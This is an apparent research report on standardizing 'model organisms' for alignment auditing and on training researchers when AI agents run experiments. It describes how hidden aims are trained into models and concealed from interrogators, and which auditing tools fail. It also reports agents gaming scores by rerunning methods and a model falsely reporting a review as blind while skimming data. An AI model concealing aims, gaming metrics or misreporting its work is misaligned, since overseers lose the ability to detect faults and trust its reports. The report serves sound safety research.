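2. Train it in. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described the flaws. They then sampled six answers to each prompt, counted how many flaws each answer exploited, and paired the two highest scorers with the two lowest. Finally, they trained the model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair, a method known as direct preference optimization (DPO).
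3. Hide it. Another AI model tried to make the organism confess. The researchers paired answers that revealed the aim with answers that concealed it, and used DPO again to teach concealment.
4. Ask investigators to find it. The researchers tried several techniques themselves but did not run a game with human teams.

The organism seems to have learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The researchers kept five of the flaws out of the DPO examples, yet DPO made the model exploit those five more often too. After the third step, the model almost never admitted its aim, even to an interrogator that already had the answer.

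Two techniques that revealed the aim of Anthropic's original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never did so with the replication. Both make a model write something other than the assistant's reply, either the user's next message or an outsider's description of the assistant. The replication started from a different base model, used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, and changed the format of the documents slightly. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

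### What AuditBench measured

Testing a method on one model organism gives little evidence of how it will do on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them. Some behaviors are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

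To plant a behavior, they trained a model either on transcripts or on documents. The transcripts were 3,000 chats that displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 fictional reports about tests in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. To hide the behavior, they either trained the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal it, or used a stronger method that also penalized the model for admitting it.

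The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the organism, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated each organism 16 times in each of 13 setups, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The table shows some of the results.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
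|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that writes many openings for the organism to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that writes the first words of many of the organism's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the organism's internal activity toward "honesty" | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the organism's text. Tools that examine or change its internals helped with some organisms, but the honesty tool did more harm than good because the steered models often produced false confessions, which misled the investigator.

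The investigator's success depended heavily on how the organisms were trained, which the averages don't show. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with document-trained organisms with the weaker hiding, and 22.2% of the time with transcript-trained organisms with the stronger hiding. On the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who had tested a tool only on the first group could have become far too confident in it.

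The scores also depend on the investigator using the tool. With the organism that fakes solutions to programming problems, one interpretability tool turned up features about competitive programming, a good clue, but the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. A more capable agent might have found it with the same tool.

### Sixty-one organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery*

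AuditBench's organisms differ in how strongly they show their behavior, and blatant flattery is easier to detect than subtle flattery. *The Model Organism Lottery* controlled for this difference. Four of its five authors were in the winter 2026 cohort of LASR Labs, a London program that trains people by having them do safety research, and the fifth was their mentor.

The researchers planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They used two small open-weight models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and seven training methods. Three of the methods were training on transcripts, training on documents, and DPO, and another three were the same methods with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, "integrated" DPO, they added the quirk to the data for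 one of OLMo's original training stages, so that the model learned it as part of more realistic training.

Three quirks, two base models and seven methods make 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

The researchers adjusted the amount of training until all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They checked this on 435 prompts that should bring the quirk out and 1,000 that should not. On the first set, the cake models showed their quirk roughly 30% of the time, the Italian food models 12% and the submarine models 75%. The average on the second set was 0.14%.

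#### How they scored the methods

They tested four interpretability methods. In the main experiments, each one starts from the difference between the organism's internal activity and the original model's.

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. An AI investigator that doesn't know the quirk reads the descriptions and guesses what it is. The score is the share of guesses that AI judges accept.
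- Activation steering adds the difference back into the organism, amplified, while it writes. The investigator compares the resulting text with normal text, and a judge rates its guess from 1 to 5.
- The logit lens translates the difference into the words it makes more likely. The score is the probability that falls on words related to the quirk.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how the model represents information from one layer to the next. (A model processes text in a series of layers, and OLMo 2 1B has 16.)

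An earlier version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, with 54 organisms, also included sparse autoencoders among its methods. The latest version omits them from the main results because only one of 12 organisms scored above the level expected from noise.

#### How far the scores depended on training

The submarine models on OLMo are the clearest example. The second column shows how often each organism mentioned submarines on military prompts. The original model did so 20.7% of the time. The other two columns show each organism's logit lens scores at the last two layers.

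| Training method | Mentions submarines | Score, second-to-last layer | Score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the highest score is about 20 times the lowest (0.687 versus 0.034), although all five organisms mention submarines about equally often. The organism that mentions them most has the lowest score. One layer earlier, the organism that was easiest to read becomes the hardest. Two groups using the same method on the "same" quirk could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

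No training method consistently produced the easiest organisms to read, though integrated DPO usually produced some of the hardest. Mixing in unrelated data made a quirk harder to detect in two of eight comparisons with activation oracles, easier in two and about the same in four, whereas earlier research had found that it reliably made detection harder. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so these differences are probably not due to chance. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the easiest organisms to read.

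Distillation, in which researchers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's answers, made quirks much harder for activation oracles to identify. The paper adds 96 students, each built on a different base model from its teacher. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in their students, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. The students still showed the quirk about as often as their teachers did. One possible reason for the drop in identification is that a student learns from its teacher's ordinary prose and never sees the unnatural training texts, which may be what reveals the quirk in many organisms.

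The researchers point out that the quirks they studied are harmless and their models small, so the exact numbers may not hold for deception in a large model. Some of the variation may also come from damage to the organisms. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 19 of the OLMo organisms and found that some had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

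But researchers can't simply correct for damage. Wang and colleagues also trained medical organisms with biases about patients. One interpretability tool revealed more about racial bias in organisms that had kept more medical accuracy, but less about gender bias in those that had kept more conversational ability.

### The resemblance to phage research before 1944

Conflicting results on model organisms are hard to trace to a cause, as conflicting burst sizes were before the phage treaty. In AuditBench, the logit lens was of little use with any type of organism, while in *The Model Organism Lottery* it picked out some submarine models easily. The two studies used base models of very different sizes, different faults and different scores. AuditBench also used the logit lens without an original model to compare the organism with, and nobody can say which of these differences matters most.

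Even basic measurements can differ between papers. Wang and colleagues report that two of the cake organisms show their false beliefs 71% of the time. The latest version of *The Model Organism Lottery* gives 23% to 34% for its OLMo cake organisms. The two groups may have tested different releases or counted the behavior differently.

The phage treaty made results comparable by reducing variety, though the T phages happened to be varied. An agreed set of model organisms would have to be varied on purpose, because a field that settled on one way of planting faults would learn mostly about that method. *The Model Organism Lottery* recommends testing every interpretability method on organisms built in several ways.

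### A draft agreement

The agreement below is an illustration written for this report, and its numbers are only meant to be plausible. No group appears to have proposed one like it.

1. Base models. All groups use OLMo 2 1B, which is cheap to run and has public training data, and Llama 3.3 70B, which can learn subtler behavior. The agreement names the exact files.
2. Training recipes. For each behavior and base model, one team builds three organisms: one trained on transcripts, one trained with DPO, and one distilled from a DPO organism on the other base model. The team publishes its data, code and settings.
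3. Hidden behaviors. The public set has four: flattery, a preference for Italian food, opposition to AI regulation, and a bias toward one country's interests. Each organism shows its behavior in 45–55% of the situations meant to trigger it and in under 1% of others. It keeps at least 95% of its base model's scores on tests of knowledge and conversation.
4. Scoring. An investigator that doesn't know the behavior makes 16 attempts on each organism, with one guess per attempt. The investigator and the judge are both open-weight models. Groups report a score for every organism, with and without access to the base model, alongside the score from chatting alone.
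5. Storage. Two institutions keep identical copies of everything. One also holds 12 secret organisms, with two further behaviors, and tests other groups' methods on them.
6. Replacement. The set expires on December 31, 2027. In its last three months, groups test their main methods on both the old set and the new one.

Combining four behaviors, three recipes and two base models gives 24 public organisms. With 16 attempts per organism, the score for a single organism has a 95% margin of error of up to 25 percentage points, but the average over all 24 has a margin of about 5 points.

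The number of guesses needs fixing because it changes the score so much. AuditBench allowed ten guesses per run. If each guess had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* also used closed models as investigators. The draft requires open-weight ones, which nobody can withdraw.

The third term would be the hardest to meet, because training that installs a behavior reliably tends to damage the model. Wang and colleagues offer a partial solution. They average the organism's weights with those of its base model:

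merged weights = (1 − *q*) × base weights + *q* × organism weights

A *q* of 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and a *q* of 0 restores the base model. In one of their medical organisms, the bias appeared as often at *q* = 0.8 as at 1, but too rarely at 0.6. As *q* fell, medical accuracy and natural-sounding reasoning recovered. A team could lower *q* until the organism passed both requirements, or discard the organism if no value worked.

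Suppose a London group reports that its tool finds the DPO organisms in 50% of attempts, and a Berkeley group gets 20% with the same tool. Under the draft, both have used the same organisms, investigator and number of guesses, so the cause is probably the tool's settings or a bug. The groups can look for it by exchanging code. Without an agreement, they might first have to rebuild each other's organisms.

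### What an agreed set would add

The main benefit of an agreed set is comparable results. Groups already reuse each other's published organisms, which critics could say is enough, but each group is still free to choose its own investigator, number of guesses and layer, and these choices can affect results as much as the organism does.

Researchers who share organisms can also build on what others learn about them. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined AuditBench's smaller organisms, which use a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The ones trained on documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker in 15.2% of the 18,584 texts they wrote, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. One of AuditBench's developers replied that its core results came from the Llama organisms, and that the Qwen ones had an unusual training format. Another commenter thought most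 of the evidence of damage was weak. Anyone who uses these organisms can now check for leaked training text first.

The drawback is that much of this knowledge concerns quirks of the organisms, not AI systems in general. Some of it is still necessary. Phage researchers had to learn how broth and salt affected plaques before they could interpret a plaque count. Similarly, alignment researchers who don't know that a model organism leaks its training text may overestimate their method.

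An agreed set would also help with teaching. Phage students learned the one-step growth experiment on material that other laboratories used, so they could compare their answers with published ones. Newcomers to alignment could search for a known fault and check their answers in the same way. A model organism with a billion weights takes up about two gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card. The risk is that a generation of researchers learns the same blind spots, as may have happened with lysogeny. Replacing the set every year would limit this risk if the new set included different kinds of fault.

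### The case against

AI models go out of date in months, whereas T2 was as useful in 1970 as in 1945. Llama 3.3 70B came out in December 2024 and is already far behind the best open-weight models. A method that works on it may fail on a model that reasons at length or detects when it is being tested. The draft therefore sets an expiry date and a period when groups use both the old and new sets, which would show how scores on the two relate. But the more often the set changes, the less time researchers have to learn its peculiarities. Changing it every year is a guess at the right compromise.

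Planted faults may also differ from faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like AuditBench's changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so its organisms may be easier to audit than a model whose fault developed gradually. Distilled organisms probably help, since they avoid some telltale signs. Using several kinds of organism also helps. *Three types of model organism* argues that if organisms built in independent ways behave alike, researchers can be more confident that a real system would behave that way.

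These remedies don't fully answer the objection. Success on even a varied set can't prove that a method would catch a natural fault. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find a fault in easy organisms is unlikely to find one in harder cases. But a method may also fail because training damaged the organism. Researchers could reasonably use an agreed set to compare methods and discard weak ones, but a high score shouldn't count as evidence that a company's model is safe.

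A fixed test also encourages people to tune their methods to it. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, a small team described a tool that looks for text the organism is much more likely to write than a trusted reference model is. Such text is often leaked training material. The team said that an investigator using this tool found AuditBench's faults 73% of the time, compared with 58.0% for AuditBench's best tool. They also said the high score could mislead, because a naturally deceptive model would have no such text to leak. The 12 secret organisms would protect against tuning to particular behaviors, but not against this problem if the same team built them in the same way, so a second team should build them.

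Biologists can generalize from mice to humans partly because both inherited many of the same genes and cell processes from a common ancestor. Alignment researchers lack this reason to generalize from Llama to Claude. Both are language models trained on large amounts of human writing, but they have no common ancestor in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes disagreement about how strongly ancestry supports such generalizations even in biology, partly because two related species may have lived in very different environments. Biologists also test whether a result holds in a second species, and alignment researchers can do the same with a second family of models. They need to use at least two base models, because the rankings in *The Model Organism Lottery* sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma.

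According to the same encyclopedia entry, standard organisms depend on stock centers, long-term funding and the free exchange of materials, and some species never became fully established because they lacked such support. Paying for two archives and a testing team may be harder than getting researchers to agree on a list of models.

Finally, research priorities may change faster than an agreement can. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. If the groups had agreed in 2024 on a standard way to map a model's circuits, part of the field might now be abandoning it.

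An agreement about organisms is less exposed to such changes because it fixes what researchers test their methods on but lets them change the methods. Lindsey's team reports progress in translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic's production monitors now use such tools. Activation oracles do the same kind of translation, but their accuracy fell by more than half when *The Model Organism Lottery* tried them on distilled students. Anthropic's new tools may be much better, and an agreed set would let outsiders compare them with other methods.

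## Hands-on practice when AI agents run the experiments

Phage students learned to run experiments because they would have to run their own when they got home. An alignment researcher can now describe an experiment to an AI agent, a language model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own, and the agent will write the code, run it and report the result. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra helps each of its researchers about as much as an extra research engineer would have in 2024 (quoted in ptd, 2026, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). If newcomers can get this much help, is it still worth teaching them to run experiments by hand?

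### Agents that reduced ten known faults

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how much of an alignment project agents can do. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document, and small open-weight models that had them. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

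1. The agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of what the other agents have tried, then picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper about the method before it has any results, so it can't change the explanation to fit them.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.

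The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half of the possible improvement. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

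For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150. Choosing the highest of so many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would score about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

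The agents also did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when they started from a researcher's idea. People still had to choose the faults and the benchmarks. This mattered because when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others.

People also had to read the results closely. Every winning method passed a check for damage to the model's general abilities, yet scores on a test of following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A method failed the check only if scores dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain this in an appendix, but someone who saw only that the methods had passed would have missed the declines.

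Agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method to try for a better score by luck. This would fool anyone who didn't know how much scores vary by chance.

### Why TASTE and TasteVal point different ways

Two other studies tested research taste and seem to disagree about whether models have it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals written by a Claude model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

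Guessing would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, and Fable 5 got about 55. With so few pairs, the margin of error is around 10 percentage points, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from guessing. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found two newer models near chance and one below it.

The human labels are uncertain too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for the preferences they felt strongly about after the discussions, and to 77% with the two-point gap. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work, so a model could in principle disagree with the experts and be right.

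*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design experiments once someone has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs each experiment but can't write code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports back, so a model can't score higher just by being a better programmer. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU.

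Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

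The studies differ because they measure different kinds of judgment. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, separates strategic taste, which is like choosing a mountain to climb, from tactical taste, which is like choosing the route. TASTE mostly measures strategic taste, and TasteVal measures only tactical taste. The same split appears in political science, where Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

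But strategy and tactics can't be the whole explanation. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the concrete approaches, which are closer to tactics.

Feedback may matter as much. A model in TasteVal gets a score after each experiment and can drop an idea that fails, whereas the models in the other studies had to judge ideas without trying them. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. But if the drop is real, it suggests that agents would be less useful in the many parts of alignment research that have no agreed score, such as looking for faults that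 nobody has thought to measure.

This evidence lacks the comparison that matters most to a training program, between an agent working alone and an agent working with a person. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study doesn't show how much an expert adds to an agent, or whether someone with a month of training adds anything.

### What to practice by hand

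One view is that newcomers should still build things themselves, because that is how they learn to notice a wrong result. No program organizer seems to have published this argument with today's agents in mind. The closest is Shlegeris's 2022 case for the small MLAB exercises, which agents couldn't do at the time. ARENA still has participants build GPT-2 from scratch, and one 2026 participant felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". That is encouraging, but it doesn't show they would catch an agent's mistake.

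TasteVal gives this view better support. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score changed between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If five identical runs score 61, 64, 62, 65 and 63, a single score of 65 from a new method would not show an improvement. People who count plaques learn this early. In Adams's example, the four counts before the burst ranged from 93 to 110, although the number of infected bacteria hadn't changed.

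The MATS fellow who had never used a GPU found more basic errors in the work of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in early 2026. The fellow asked for blind reviews, in which one agent compares two datasets without knowing which behavior to look for. Claude often put the behavior's name in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. When it had to read many responses, it sometimes checked fewer than a tenth of them. It also dismissed inconvenient results as noise.

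Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But to catch them, the fellow needed to know what makes a review blind and to open the files, and practice writing code doesn't directly teach either.

This supports the opposing view, that programs should spend the time on choosing questions, directing agents and checking their work. *AI Scientists on Scientific Taste*, a commentary on biotechnology, argues that new researchers should spend much more of their early time working out what they should do, "not just what they can do". Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor for alignment, in which people would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine the best ones. Cost is a strong argument for this, since an agent in their study cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* also proposes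 more time for choosing questions.

Choosing questions is much harder to teach than running experiments. Participants find out within minutes if they have built a transformer incorrectly, but may not find out for months that they picked a poor question. TASTE suggests that two experienced researchers would often disagree in their first impressions of such a question. Programs could at least copy how Baig and colleagues collected their labels, by having participants score proposals alone, argue in pairs and score them again. Some of the researchers' disagreements came from misreadings, which a short conversation can fix.

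Programs should probably have students do a few exercises by hand, chosen because they show what normal results look like, and let agents write most of the other code, since students gain less from more practice at routine coding. The search for an induction head is a good exercise to keep because it teaches habits that students also need when checking an agent's work.

ARENA could test this by randomly assigning half of a cohort to do the exercises by hand and half to do them with agents. At the end, everyone would get an agent's report on an experiment with five planted errors, such as test questions in the training data or a conclusion from one lucky run. If the number of errors that people find has a standard deviation of 1.2, the smallest true difference that two groups of 13 would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 1.3 errors:

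2.8 × 1.2 × √(1/13 + 1/13) ≈ 1.3

(The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance.) ARENA would therefore need to combine several cohorts to detect a smaller effect.

### What programs have changed so far

ARENA's 8.0 cohort requested agentic coding among its most frequent additions, along with red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check). ARENA said it would weigh these requests against its existing plans. Participants already build an agent in the evaluations week, and their average confidence in doing so rose from 4.5 to 8.3 out of 10.

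Some participants also wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. This guidance may be more valuable than advice on how to instruct an agent, which goes out of date with each new model. Participants who understand random variation can use that knowledge to check any model's work.

The MATS fellow advised using agents for nearly all coding but limiting how many experiments to run at once. When the fellow supervised four, all four had critical logical flaws because the fellow couldn't keep track of them. Two worked better, with another agent or two for small jobs such as making graphs. The fellow also had Claude write a simple program that displayed training data in a readable form, which made it easier to look through the data before using it.

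MATS has changed its admissions more visibly. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and language models graded the rest. Many empirical streams then tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the test results with mentors' decisions about whom to rank for a place.

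| Test result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test was a modest predictor of these decisions. Applicants whom a mentor ranked had higher test scores than applicants whom nobody ranked in about 63% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Grades from the written applications did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. But mentors could apparently see the test results, so some of the agreement may come from mentors relying on them. A better check would be whether high scorers go on to do better research, which MATS could start to examine now that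 the summer cohort has finished.

Other programs could face the problem shown in the last row of the table. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI scored almost exactly as well as the top group, so any cheating MATS missed would have looked like excellent taste. Supervising the test would solve this. MATS could also let all applicants use an agent and grade them on the mistakes they find in its answer, which is closer to the work they would do as fellows.
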